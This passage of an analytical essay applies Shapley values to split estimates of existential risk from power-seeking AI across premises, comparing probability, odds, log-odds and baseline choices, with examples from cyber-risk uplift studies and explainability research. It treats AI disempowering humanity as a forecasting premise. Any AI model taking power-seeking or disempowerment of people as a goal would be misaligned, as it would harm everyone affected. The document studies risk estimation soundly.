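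Murray and colleagues then applied the Shapley value to the logarithm of total risk. As with Carlsmith's premises, each factor's value reduces to the logarithm of a ratio, in this case its AI-assisted mean divided by its baseline mean. They chose logarithms because Shapley values sum to a total, whereas their risk factors are multiplied together. They also wanted to avoid giving a necessary factor too little credit because the credit is shared with other factors.

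Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 10 and the damage per successful attack by 2, so total risk rises twentyfold. If risk is measured in dollars, the Shapley value splits the joint effect evenly between the two factors and attributes 71% of the increase to the extra attackers. On the log scale, their share is 77%. It is debatable whether 71% is too low, since the extra attackers would do only half as much harm if the damage per successful attack had not doubled. But the log-scale share has a clear meaning because it depends only on how many times each factor multiplied the risk.

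None of the four factors was a clear driver across the nine models. A factor that was crucial in one model could be unimportant in another, or even lower the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change. Murray and colleagues also divided the change in the probability of success among the steps of an attack. Five steps mattered more than the rest, but their importance also varied between models. For example, getting into the network was among the most important steps in many models and had a negative value in others.

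The choice of scale probably doesn't explain this result, because dividing dollars instead would leave the factors within each model in the same order, from the largest increase to the largest decrease. The use of simulated experts is a bigger concern. On the ransomware model that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. An estimate that is 70% too low shifts a factor by −1.20 on the log scale, more than Alignment Difficulty's whole contribution to Carlsmith's total. If the simulated experts' estimates were similarly low in the other models, the shares there give too little weight to the number of attackers and the damage they do. The study advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

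### What absolute values hide

To compare models, Murray and colleagues turned each log ratio into a percentage by dividing it by the sum of the absolute values of all the log ratios:

100 × φ_i / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + |φ₃| + |φ₄|)

Each percentage is a factor's contribution, with its plus or minus sign, divided by the sum of the sizes of all the contributions. The percentages therefore add up to 100% when their signs are ignored. An ordinary share would divide by the net change instead. The two methods give the same percentages if every factor raises the risk, but not if some raise it and others lower it, as happened in several of these models.

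Consider two invented models in which only two factors change.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | × 2 | × 2 |
| Probability of success | × 0.51 | × 1.96 |
| Total risk | × 1.02 | × 3.92 |
| Percentages by absolute values | +50.7%, −49.3% | +50.7%, +49.3% |
| Ordinary shares | +3,500%, −3,400% | +50.7%, +49.3% |

The ordinary shares for Model A are correct but absurd, because they express two large movements as multiples of a 2% change. Dividing by absolute values avoids this. But the number of attackers then gets +50.7% in both models, although the risk hardly changes in Model A and almost quadruples in Model B. The signed percentages for Model A add up to 1.4%, which shows that the factors nearly cancel, but not how much the risk changes. If the number of attackers and the probability of success both rose by only 1%, each would get 50%, much as in Model B.

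The signs of the percentages can also mislead. With the best AI of October 2025, all four factors in the espionage model fell, so their percentages are all negative and add up to −100%. Ordinary shares of the same fall would all be positive, since each factor helped to cause it. In a model where total risk fell, a factor with a positive percentage worked against the fall. Murray and colleagues, however, describe a high value as a sign that the factor is responsible for the uplift.

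Some of the negative values may come from the shape of the simulated experts' ranges rather than from a belief that AI hinders attackers. Murray and colleagues found that these ranges were sometimes narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline range. Where the baseline range included a small chance of very high values, cutting off that tail lowered the mean even if the most likely value did not change. In the percentages, such a drop looks the same as a real loss of effectiveness.

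Publishing each factor's multiplier beside its percentage would solve most of these problems. It would take no extra calculation, because the log ratio is the logarithm of that multiplier. Carlsmith's shares avoid the cancellation problem because they are measured from a starting point of 100% for each premise, so every premise can only lower the product. If each premise started at 50% instead, Incentives would raise the product and Alignment Difficulty would lower it, and the choice between net and absolute totals would matter for his argument too.

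## Shares on the odds and log-odds scales

Premises cannot start out certain on the odds scale, just as they cannot start out false on the log-probability scale. If all six of Carlsmith's premises start out certain, the probability of catastrophe is 100% and its odds are infinite (1 divided by 0). The drop from there to odds of 0.0542 is also infinite, so it cannot be divided into meaningful shares.

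Odds are defined when every premise starts out false, since 0/(1 − 0) is 0. But each premise then gets one sixth of the rise in odds, for the same reason as on the probability scale. Log-odds are negative infinity when every premise is false and positive infinity when every premise is certain.

The calculation works only if the overall probability starts strictly between 0 and 1, so at least one premise must start below 100%. Starting just short of certainty is allowed but not very useful, because nearly the whole fall in the odds then comes from whichever premise is changed first. It is better to start from another person's estimates, so that the shares describe a disagreement between two people.

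### Carlsmith against Soares

Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument has three premises. It keeps Possibility and Alignment Difficulty, drops Incentives, and merges the last three premises into one, called Combined Catastrophe here. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed the report, gave his own probability for each of the three.

| Premise | What it claims, for the years up to 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares ÷ Carlsmith |
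|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% | 1.31 |
| Alignment Difficulty | Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% | 2.71 |
| Combined Catastrophe | Deployed systems of the dangerous kind disempower humanity on the scale of an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.75 |
| Product | All three | 4.55% | 76.7% | 16.9 |

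Carlsmith gives Alignment Difficulty 35% here and 40% in the longer version. The 40% assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, and he thinks a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive without them. His numbers imply a probability of only 15% without such incentives, since 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35.

The two versions are slightly inconsistent. Any catastrophe that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three, so the shorter version should give at least 5.14%, but it gives 4.55%. Combined Catastrophe would have to be at least 22.6% to make them consistent. Carlsmith was choosing round numbers, and both products round to 5%.

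Soares's numbers don't match the premises exactly either, because he considers a somewhat broader class of dangerous AI than APS systems. He also thinks his 77% is probably too low, partly because he distrusts estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of premises. Carlsmith and Soares differ most on Combined Catastrophe. Carlsmith expects that smaller failures will give people warning and a chance to correct the problem. Soares thinks AI systems are unlikely to spend long at the level where they can do a trillion dollars of damage but can't yet take over, and he expects governments and companies to respond badly to any warnings that do come.

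The Shapley value divides the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's totals among the premises, each of which moves from Carlsmith's number to Soares's. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies the same construction to banks' loss forecasts, which can change between two runs because several inputs changed at once.

Three premises give eight combinations of old and new values. Neither Carlsmith nor Soares calculated them, but they follow from the numbers above.

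| Premises at Soares's number | Probability | Log-probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.55% | −3.090 | 0.048 | −3.043 |
| Possibility | 5.95% | −2.822 | 0.063 | −2.760 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 12.35% | −2.092 | 0.141 | −1.960 |
| Combined Catastrophe | 21.61% | −1.532 | 0.276 | −1.288 |
| Possibility and Alignment Difficulty | 16.15% | −1.823 | 0.193 | −1.647 |
| Possibility and Combined Catastrophe | 28.26% | −1.264 | 0.394 | −0.931 |
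| Alignment Difficulty and Combined Catastrophe | 58.66% | −0.533 | 1.419 | 0.350 |
| All three | 76.71% | −0.265 | 3.294 | 1.192 |

The weights are the same as in the three-factor example of spending on a foreign good: 1/3 when a premise moves first or last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can move second. On the odds scale, Possibility's Shapley value is

(0.063 − 0.048)/3 + (0.193 − 0.141)/6 + (0.394 − 0.276)/6 + (3.294 − 1.419)/3 = 0.659

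The odds rise by 3.246 in total, so its share is 20.3%. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| Scale | Total change | Possibility | Alignment Difficulty | Combined Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 72.2 points | 11.4% | 36.9% | 51.7% |
| Log-probability | 2.825 | 9.5% | 35.3% | 55.2% |
| Odds | 3.246 | 20.3% | 37.3% | 42.4% |
| Log-odds | 4.236 | 11.5% | 36.1% | 52.4% |

The premises rank in the same order on all four scales. The sizes of their shares are also fairly similar on three of the scales, but on the odds scale the share for Possibility, the disagreement about timelines, is nearly twice what it is on the probability scale.

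### Why odds favour the last move

When a probability rises from P to P′, the odds rise by

(P′ − P) / [(1 − P)(1 − P′)]

A percentage point adds more to the odds at higher probabilities, because the odds are p/(1 − p) and the denominator shrinks as p approaches 100%. If Possibility moves first, it raises the probability from 4.55% to 5.95% and adds an average of 0.011 to the odds per percentage point. If it moves last, it raises the probability from 58.7% to 76.7% and adds an average of 0.104 per point.

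Possibility therefore adds 120 times as much to the odds when it moves last as when it moves first, compared with 13 times as much on the probability scale. About 95% of Possibility's Shapley value on the odds scale comes from the two orders in which it moves last.

The other premises get the same boost when they move last. Averaged over all the orders, the last move accounts for 81% of the total rise in the odds, 59% of the rise in probability, 46% of the rise in log-odds and 33% of the rise in log-probability. Every premise moves last equally often, so a scale on which the last move accounts for most of the rise pulls all the shares towards one third. Possibility, which has the smallest share, gains the most.

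On the odds scale, the shares get closer to equal as the higher total approaches certainty. Suppose someone even more worried than Soares gave all three premises 99.9%. Their disagreement with Carlsmith would split into shares of 33.2%, 33.4% and 33.4% on the odds scale, but still 16.4%, 35.3% and 48.3% on the probability scale. The shares are the same for a fall from 99.9% to Carlsmith's numbers, because reversing every move only changes the signs of the contributions and their total. Starting near certainty is therefore of little use with odds, since the shares come out almost equal.

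Soares says that most of the hope in his numbers comes from the chance that AI takes longer than he expects. His numbers give humanity a 23.3% chance of avoiding this catastrophe, and 15 of those points come from his doubt about Possibility, the premise about timelines. Timelines therefore account for about 64% of his hope but, on the probability scale, only 11% of his disagreement with Carlsmith, who also has doubts about timelines and has much larger doubts about everything else. The odds scale gives timelines more weight because, when catastrophe is already likely, a small change in the chance of avoiding it changes the odds a lot.

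### When all the probabilities are small

At low probabilities, odds and probability are almost equal, because P/(1 − P) = P + P² + P³ + … and the terms after the first are tiny. For example, a probability of 4.55% gives odds of 0.0477.

Only the size of the overall probability in each combination matters, so the individual premises can be large. For example, a sceptic might give Possibility 50%, Alignment Difficulty 20% and Combined Catastrophe 5%, for a product of 0.5%. None of the eight combinations of this sceptic's and Carlsmith's estimates exceeds 4.55%.

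| Scale | Possibility | Alignment Difficulty | Combined Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 13.4% | 27.3% | 59.3% |
| Odds | 13.6% | 27.5% | 58.9% |
| Log-probability | 11.9% | 25.3% | 62.8% |
| Log-odds | 11.9% | 25.4% | 62.7% |

If two people both think the risk is a few percent or less, the only choice of scale that matters much is whether to use logarithms. The choice between odds and probability starts to matter when at least one of them thinks catastrophe is fairly likely.

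### The case for log-odds

One argument for log-odds is that the shares shouldn't depend on whether people describe their disagreement as being about catastrophe or survival. The odds of survival are 1 divided by the odds of catastrophe, so switching from one to the other only changes the sign of the log-odds. The Shapley values all change sign too, and the shares stay the same. The probability scale also has this property, since a rise of 72.2 points in the chance of catastrophe is a fall of 72.2 points in the chance of survival, but the log-probability and odds scales do not.

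| Scale | Shares for catastrophe | Shares for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 11.4 / 36.9 / 51.7 | 11.4 / 36.9 / 51.7 |
| Log-probability | 9.5 / 35.3 / 55.2 | 15.5 / 37.5 / 47.0 |
| Odds | 20.3 / 37.3 / 42.4 | 11.4 / 36.9 / 51.7 |
| Log-odds | 11.5 / 36.1 / 52.4 | 11.5 / 36.1 / 52.4 |

(The percentages are for Possibility, Alignment Difficulty and Combined Catastrophe, in that order.)

Dividing the odds of survival gives exactly the same shares as dividing the probability. The odds of survival are 1/P − 1. Each of the eight combinations has an opposite, in which the other premises have moved. The probabilities of a combination and its opposite always multiply to the same number, because together they contain each of Carlsmith's estimates once and each of Soares's once. So 1/P for one combination is a constant times P for its opposite. Dividing the odds of survival is therefore like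 dividing the probability with the premises moved in reverse order, and the Shapley value gives each order and its reverse equal weight.

Shares on the odds scale depend on whether the odds are stated for or against catastrophe, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use odds. With the same estimates, timelines account for 11.4% of the disagreement using the odds against catastrophe and 20.3% using the odds in favour.

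The other argument for log-odds comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. The new odds are the old odds times a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whose probability of default rises from 10% to 20% when the lender learns how much of their available credit the applicant is using. The odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the information adds ln 2.25 = 0.81 to the log-odds.

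On this view, a change in log-odds measures the amount of evidence needed to produce that change. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a documentation page for software that explains models with Shapley values, compares a rise from 98% to 99.99% with a rise from 50% to 60%. The first rise is about 2 percentage points and the second is 10, but in log-odds the first is 13 times as large. According to the page, people who care about the strength of evidence should prefer log-odds, and people who care only about the change in probability should use probability.

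### The case against log-odds

Log-odds suit evidence, but the premises in Carlsmith's argument are steps that all have to happen. A naive Bayes classifier, which sorts cases into categories, treats each piece of evidence as independent of the others once the category is known, so each piece adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. For two categories and a suitable choice of reference cases, *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves that these amounts match the Shapley values, apart from a constant that is the same for every case.

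A chain of premises has no fixed amounts on this scale. When premise i moves from s_i to p_i and the overall probability goes from P to P′, the log-odds change by

ln(p_i/s_i) + ln[(1 − P)/(1 − P′)]

The first term, the log ratio, is the same in every order, but the second depends on which premises have already moved. Possibility adds 0.283 to the log-odds if it moves first and 0.842 if it moves last. The log-probability scale has only the first term, so Possibility always adds 0.268 on that scale.

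The changes in the premises' log-odds don't add up to the change in the conclusion's log-odds, either. Going from 35% to 95% on Alignment Difficulty changes that premise's log-odds by 3.56. The corresponding changes are 1.12 for Possibility and 4.33 for Combined Catastrophe. The three changes total 9.01, more than twice the change of 4.24 in the log-odds of catastrophe.

Even a real piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount only under strict conditions. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that if a credit file records the same missed payment in two places, whichever entry the lender reads first supplies all the evidence and the other adds nothing. The match with Bayes' rule is therefore a good reason to use log-odds to record how far a person's overall probability has moved. It is a weaker reason to use them to divide that movement among the premises of a conjunction, since log-probability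 gives each premise one value regardless of the order in which the premises are considered. The drawback of log-probability is that it gives different shares for catastrophe and survival.

The two requirements conflict, and none of the four scales meets both. In this example, the choice between log-probability and log-odds matters little, because it changes no share by more than 3 points.

### Why the ranking stays the same

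Combined Catastrophe ranks first on all four scales, Alignment Difficulty second and Possibility third. Any scale that rises whenever the probability rises would give the same ranking, which is the order of the premises' log ratios, ln(p_i/s_i), as long as no value is 0 and the scale is finite for every combination.

To prove it, let g be any strictly increasing function of the overall probability, and let r_i = p_i/s_i be the factor by which premise i multiplies that probability when it moves. Take premises A and B with r_A > r_B. Pair each order in which A moves before B with the order that swaps A and B and keeps every other premise in the same position.

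- Let x be the overall probability just before the earlier of the two places. In one order A moves there and contributes g(x·r_A) − g(x). In the other, B moves there and contributes g(x·r_B) − g(x).
- Let y be the overall probability just before the later place, leaving out the factor for whichever of A and B has already moved. When A moves there, it contributes g(y·r_A·r_B) − g(y·r_B). When B moves there, it contributes g(y·r_A·r_B) − g(y·r_A).
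- Add up A's two contributions and subtract B's two. Most of the terms cancel, leaving [g(x·r_A) − g(x·r_B)] + [g(y·r_A) − g(y·r_B)].

Both brackets are positive because r_A is larger than r_B and g is increasing. A therefore contributes more than B over every such pair of orders. The pairs cover all the orders, so A has the larger Shapley value. If r_A equals r_B, both brackets are zero and the two values are equal.

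Each Shapley value also has the same sign on every scale, because in every order a premise raises the overall probability if its estimate is above its starting value and lowers it if its estimate is below.

Wang and colleagues (2024) proved essentially the same result for training data in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, which examines when Shapley values pick out the best examples for training a model. If the model's performance is an increasing function of a sum of weights, one for each example, the Shapley values never rank a lower-weighted example above a higher-weighted one. A product of premises has this form, with log ratios as the weights.

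The result applies to signed values, ranked from the largest increase to the largest decrease. A ranking by size alone can still change with the scale when some premises go up and others go down. Suppose three premises move from 40% to 80%, from 75% to 36% and from 90% to 18%. On the log-probability scale, the first contributes +0.69 and the second −0.73, so the second is larger in size. On the probability scale, they contribute +12.9 and −11.7 percentage points, so the first is larger. Anyone who ranks premises by size alone therefore has to say which scale they used.

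### The same question in machine learning

Researchers who use Shapley values to explain models face a similar choice, because many models can output either a probability or log-odds. They have found that the ranking of the inputs changes with the scale, even though log-odds always rise when probability does.

An example on the SHAP page uses an invented model that adds 1 to the log-odds if feature A is above 0, and 100 if feature B is above 1.5, which B rarely is. For a case that meets neither condition, the Shapley values in log-odds are −0.5 for A and −6 for B. After conversion to probability they are −0.11 and −0.03, so A matters more. B loses nearly all its importance because adding 100 to the log-odds can't raise a probability by more than 1.

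Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often Shapley values on the log-odds and probability scales lead to different conclusions. They used a simple model with two features and simulated a million cases for each setting. When the features varied moderately, the more important feature differed between the scales in 3.5% to 5.5% of cases, and the sign of a feature's contribution differed in 6.5% to 10.7%. When the features hardly varied, these differences almost disappeared.

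These results don't contradict the proof, because such explanations usually have no single starting value for a feature. They average the model's output over the many values the feature takes in the data, and that average depends on the scale. Sudjianto and Burakov show this with log-odds of 0 and 4, which average to 2. The corresponding probabilities are 50% and 98.2%, and their average has log-odds of 1.05.

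*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) found that the better scale can depend on the logic of the decision. The study tested models that return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Delaunay planted secret rules in their instructions, such as treating a medical note as urgent if it contained certain code words, and tried to recover the rules from Shapley calculations on pairs of words. When any one of three words was enough, the calculations recovered the rule in 89% of cases on the log-odds scale and 57% on the probability scale. One word had already pushed the probability close to 100%, so the others could hardly raise it further.

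When two words both had to be present, which is the structure of Carlsmith's argument, the probability scale recovered the rule every time and the log-odds scale did so in 92% of cases. The gap is about two cases out of 26, so it is slight evidence for preferring probability with conjunctions. Delaunay's explanation, that log-odds magnify small, meaningless fluctuations near 0%, is at least relevant to a chain of premises.

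The proof covers Carlsmith and Soares because each premise has exactly one starting value. It would not cover a comparison that took starting values from a panel of people and averaged the results. If the panel's numbers for different premises are independent, averaging on the probability scale is the same as starting each premise at the panel's ordinary average. Averaging on the log-probability scale is the same as starting at the geometric average, which is lower whenever people disagree. With two panellists at 1% and 99%, the ordinary average is 50% and the geometric average is about 10%. A premise that Carlsmith puts at 40% would then lower the estimate on the probability scale but raise it on the log-probability scale.

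## How the starting point decides the ranking

Either Alignment Difficulty or Catastrophe can rank first among Carlsmith's six premises, depending on the value each premise has before his estimate replaces it. The table below gives the shares from three starting points. The "false" column uses the probability scale because zero has no logarithm, and the other two use log-probability.

| Premise | Estimate | From false | From 50% | From certain |
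|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 16.7% | 22.0% | 14.5% |
| Incentives | 80% | 16.7% | 39.5% | 7.5% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 16.7% | −18.7% | 30.9% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 16.7% | 22.0% | 14.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 16.7% | −18.7% | 30.9% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 16.7% | 53.9% | 1.7% |
| Product at the start | | 0% | 1.6% | 100% |

If every premise starts as false, the risk stays at zero until all six have been given their estimated probabilities, so the premises tie. Starting with every premise certain instead puts the risk at 100%, and the two premises at 40% bring it down the most because they are the most doubtful.

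If the starting point is 50% for each of the six premises, their product is 1.6%, and Carlsmith's product is 3.29 times as large. His estimate for Catastrophe multiplies the starting product by 1.9, the one for Incentives by 1.6, and those for Possibility and Power-Seeking by 1.3 each. His estimates for Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment reduce it, multiplying it by 0.8 each. Catastrophe ranks first because he gives it the highest probability, which is also why it ranks last when the starting point is 100%. The shares from 50% are similar on the probability scale, with Catastrophe at 54.4% and Alignment Difficulty at −20.5%.

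### Negative shares

Alignment Difficulty's share is −18.7% because Carlsmith thinks the premise is less than 50% likely. Replacing the 50% starting value with his estimate lowers the product, while the changes to the four premises with positive shares raise it. Those four shares add up to 137.5%, and the two negative shares bring the total to 100%.

Raising the probability of any premise, including Alignment Difficulty, raises the estimate. If Carlsmith raised Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 50%, his product would rise from 5.1% to 6.4%. *Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) discusses a condition called individual monotonicity, which the Shapley value satisfies. Under this condition, an input cannot have a negative value if moving it never lowers the result. The negative value for Alignment Difficulty therefore means that the change in this premise from its starting point lowered the estimate,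 not that difficult alignment makes catastrophe less likely.

Negative shares also occur in lending. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a simulated loan applicant whose log-odds of default were 1.76 higher than those of applicants who had just passed. The applicant's late payments contributed 1.87, more than the whole gap, because other parts of the credit record were better than the comparison group's and offset some of the increase.

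### The switch at 61%

If all six premises start at the same value, only two rankings are possible, apart from the tie at zero. Catastrophe always has the largest rise or smallest fall, and the two premises at 40% always have the smallest rise or largest fall. Catastrophe therefore has the largest share when the product rises, but the two premises at 40% come first when it falls, because dividing each contribution by a negative total reverses the order.

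The switch happens at a starting value of 61.0%, the geometric mean of the six estimates. Six premises at 61.0% have the same product as Carlsmith's six, so the total change is zero and the shares are undefined. Near that value, the shares become enormous.

| Value at which every premise starts | Alignment Difficulty's log ratio | Alignment Difficulty's share | Catastrophe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
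| 60% | −0.41 | −421% | 477% |
| 62% | −0.44 | 437% | −425% |

Changing the arbitrary starting value by two percentage points moves Alignment Difficulty from an extremely negative share of the total to the largest positive share, although its log ratio barely changes. The log ratios are therefore safer to report than the shares whenever some premises rise and others fall. Dividing by the sum of absolute values, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks, keeps the percentages below 100%. With a starting value of 50%, this method gives Catastrophe 30.8% and Alignment Difficulty −10.7%, but Catastrophe still ranks first.

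### When a premise comes true

Suppose a company builds an affordable APS system, so that Possibility goes from 65% to 100%, and Carlsmith keeps his other five estimates. The product rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. How Possibility's share changes depends entirely on the starting point.

| Starting point | Possibility, before | Possibility, after | Alignment Difficulty, before | Alignment Difficulty, after |
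|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 42.8% | −18.7% | −13.8% |
| Certain | 14.5% | 0% | 30.9% | 36.1% |
| Carlsmith's 2021 estimates | no change to divide | 100% | no change to divide | 0% |

Possibility drops out of the ranking if we start from certainty, because no doubt about it remains. It moves ahead of Catastrophe into first place if we start from 50%, and it accounts for the whole change if we start from Carlsmith's own earlier estimates. Changing the starting point does not change how necessary Possibility or Alignment Difficulty is.

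The zero is the most misleading of these figures. A reader who saw only the shares measured from certainty might think timelines had stopped mattering, when they had just raised the risk by half. Medical imaging has a similar problem. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that look for disease in scans and in recordings of pressure in the gullet. Researchers often compare a recording with a blank one to find out which part led to a diagnosis. But in some gullet disorders the sign of disease is missing pressure, which also looks blank. The diseased region then matches the starting point and gets no credit, although it is the reason for the diagnosis.

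### The case for certainty

Starting from certainty has practical advantages. It requires no numbers beyond Carlsmith's own. The conclusion starts at 100% however many premises there are, and no share can be negative. Each log ratio also converts easily into the number of times doubt about that premise halves the risk.

Nobody is certain of all six premises, but this is a weak objection to starting from 100% on each, because Carlsmith's estimate is a product and multiplication works the same way at 100% as at 40%. The objection matters more for neural networks, which can give strange answers to inputs unlike any they have seen. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an average state of the weather or climate, a common starting point, may never occur, and that a model trained on realistic states may behave oddly there.

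A better objection is that the shares from certainty only show why the estimate isn't close to 100%, while many readers find 5% alarmingly high and want to know why it isn't close to zero. The shares from certainty give almost nothing to Catastrophe, but if Carlsmith had been undecided about that premise and put it at 50%, his product would have been 2.7%, so his confidence in it nearly doubles his estimate.

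### Two kinds of ignorance

Starting each premise at 50% is appealing because it seems to assume nothing. Starting a premise at 100% treats it as certain, so the shares depend on that assumption as well as on the estimate.

Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, makes a related argument about programs that classify text. To measure how much a word matters, a Shapley calculation usually replaces it with other words, which can themselves influence the result. In one example, changing "plot" to "practice" in the film-review phrase "plot is fun but brief" raised a program's probability that the review was negative from 3% to 51%. Lu therefore gives more weight to replacements that leave the program's probabilities close to even across the possible answers. On five collections of text, this produced word rankings that matched the program's behaviour more closely.

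A probability of 50% expresses the most uncertainty about a single premise, but setting every premise to 50% does not express the most uncertainty about the conclusion. With six premises, the probability of catastrophe starts at 1.6%, which most people would regard as fairly optimistic. With the three premises of Carlsmith's shorter version, it starts at 12.5%. Both starting points are meant to express the same ignorance, but the second is eight times as high because he merged some premises and dropped another.

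This also affects the shares. In the longer version, Carlsmith's product is more than three times the ignorance value, so the total change is a rise and Alignment Difficulty's share is −18.7%. In the shorter version, his product is 4.55%, little more than a third of the ignorance value, so the total change is a fall and the premise's share is +35.3%. Yet in both versions he thinks the premise is probably false and that the risk is about 5%.

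Someone who defends starting from ignorance could instead start from an even chance of catastrophe. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) do something similar for image classifiers in *FRInGe*. They object that a black or noisy image is an arbitrary way to represent "no information", and instead define it as the classifier giving every possible answer equal probability. With only two answers, catastrophe or no catastrophe, that means 50% for the conclusion.

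Many sets of probabilities for the six premises multiply to 50%. The most even-handed set gives each premise 89.1%. Another gives Alignment Difficulty 50% and the other five 100%.

| Starting values | Chance of catastrophe at the start | Alignment Difficulty | Disempowerment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every premise | 1.6% | −18.7% | −18.7% | 53.9% |
| 89.1% for every premise | 50% | 35.2% | 35.2% | −2.8% |
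| 50% for Alignment Difficulty, 100% for the others | 50% | 9.8% | 40.3% | 2.3% |

(The columns on the right are shares on the log-probability scale.)

The ranking reverses when the starting point represents ignorance about the conclusion instead of ignorance about the premises. Even two starting points that both put the conclusion at 50% can give Alignment Difficulty different shares, 35.2% and 9.8%. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reports the same problem with neural networks. It recommends starting from a neutral input, which lies on the boundary between two answers, but notes that different neutral inputs can lead to very different explanations.

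Starting every premise at 50% is the hardest choice to defend of those considered here. The result depends on how the author happened to divide up the argument, so the choice is less neutral than it looks.

### Real estimates as starting points

Another approach is to start from a real person's estimates. *Why this and not that?* (2025) studies explanations that answer questions of the form "Why P, but not Q?", which people tend to ask when they expected Q. A reader of Carlsmith's report who expected 77%, or 0.5%, has such a question. If the starting point is that reader's own probabilities for the six premises, the shares show which premises account for the difference between the two estimates.

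Geiger and colleagues make the best case for realistic starting points. They generated a healthy version of each patient's image and started from that. Across three sets of medical images, the explanations picked out the diseased areas more accurately than those that started from blank, blurred or random images. In artificial data where the true healthy version was known, the explanations got steadily worse as the starting point moved away from it.

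But Carlsmith's argument can be compared with that of anyone who disagrees with him, whereas a patient's image has one natural counterpart, an image of the same patient without the disease. If a rival differs from him only on Incentives, that premise gets 100% of the gap between their estimates. A premise on which they agree gets none of it, even if both are badly wrong about it.

The choice between realistic comparisons can change which reason ranks first. Sudjianto and Burakov compared simulated loan applicants who had been turned down with two groups who had narrowly passed, one chosen at random and the other chosen because their records most resembled the applicant's. For 32% of the rejected applicants, switching groups changed the leading reason for rejection. Replacing the lender's fitted model with the simulation's true formula for default risk changed it for only about 7%.

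The applicant with the late payments was one of those affected. Compared with the random sample, the applicant's main problem was late payments. Everyone in the more similar group had also paid late, and compared with them, the applicant's main problem was the use of credit cards and other revolving credit. Neither explanation is false. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the Shapley rule doesn't favour either group, and American lending rules describe more than one acceptable comparison.

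Using an earlier estimate by the same person as the starting point avoids having to choose a rival. Banks already make this comparison, and *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* gives the example of loan-loss forecasts made in February and May 2026. Because both forecasts exist, nobody has to defend an imaginary starting point. This would be the natural way to explain why Carlsmith's total rose from 5% to more than 10%, but he didn't publish his new probabilities for the premises. The totals alone can't be used to tell which premises changed, since a rise in Alignment Difficulty alone or in Disempowerment alone could account for the whole increase.

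Even with both sets of numbers, the calculation could split a single change of mind among several premises. According to the bank study, every mixture of old and new inputs has to make sense, and inputs that can't change separately should count as one. If Carlsmith changed his view on how readily agents seek power, he might revise Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking at once, and combining the old number for one with the new number for the other would describe an opinion he never held. Comparisons over time also don't explain the first estimate, because they cover only later changes.

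### The baseline debate in machine learning

Researchers who explain machine-learning models call the starting point a baseline. Their explanations depend on the baseline, and they disagree about whether this is a problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that it usually isn't. They cite earlier research in which two common baselines produced attributions of opposite sign for most of a model's inputs. They consider this a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline, or presents the result as the one true explanation. Otherwise they consider the dependence correct, because different baselines correspond to different questions.

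*Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) called the dependence on the baseline beneficial. For a neural network that predicts average global temperature from maps, different baselines gave different patterns, which the study treated as answers to different scientific questions. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), on models of physical systems, advises researchers to report the baseline with every explanation and warns that the results from two baselines may not be correlated.

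*RelShap* (2026), a study of explanations for tabular data, reports that the choice of comparison data has a negligible effect as long as the candidates resemble one another. This is partly true of Carlsmith's premises. Starting them all at 90% instead of 100% leaves Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment in the lead, with 34.7% each instead of 30.9%. But the similarity of two starting points matters less than whether the total change has the same sign from both. Starting points of 60% and 62% are even closer together, yet they give opposite rankings because the total change is positive from one and negative from the other.

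Adding axioms doesn't settle the choice of starting point either. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (Christiansen, 2023) uses nine axioms, where Shapley needed only a few, to cover functions of ordinary numbers, but they take the starting point as given. One of them requires that converting the inputs to other units leave the result unchanged, provided that the starting point stays where it is.

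The disagreement is easier to resolve for Carlsmith's argument than for a neural network. An image classifier has no obvious way to run without part of an image, so researchers have to invent a stand-in, and they can reasonably disagree about which one best represents absence. A premise always has a probability, so it needs no stand-in, and the choice of starting point depends only on which comparison the reader cares about. Sarpong and Commey's test therefore suits the argument well. "Catastrophe accounts for 53.9%" fails the test, while "Catastrophe accounts for 53.9% of the log increase from a coin toss on every premise" passes.

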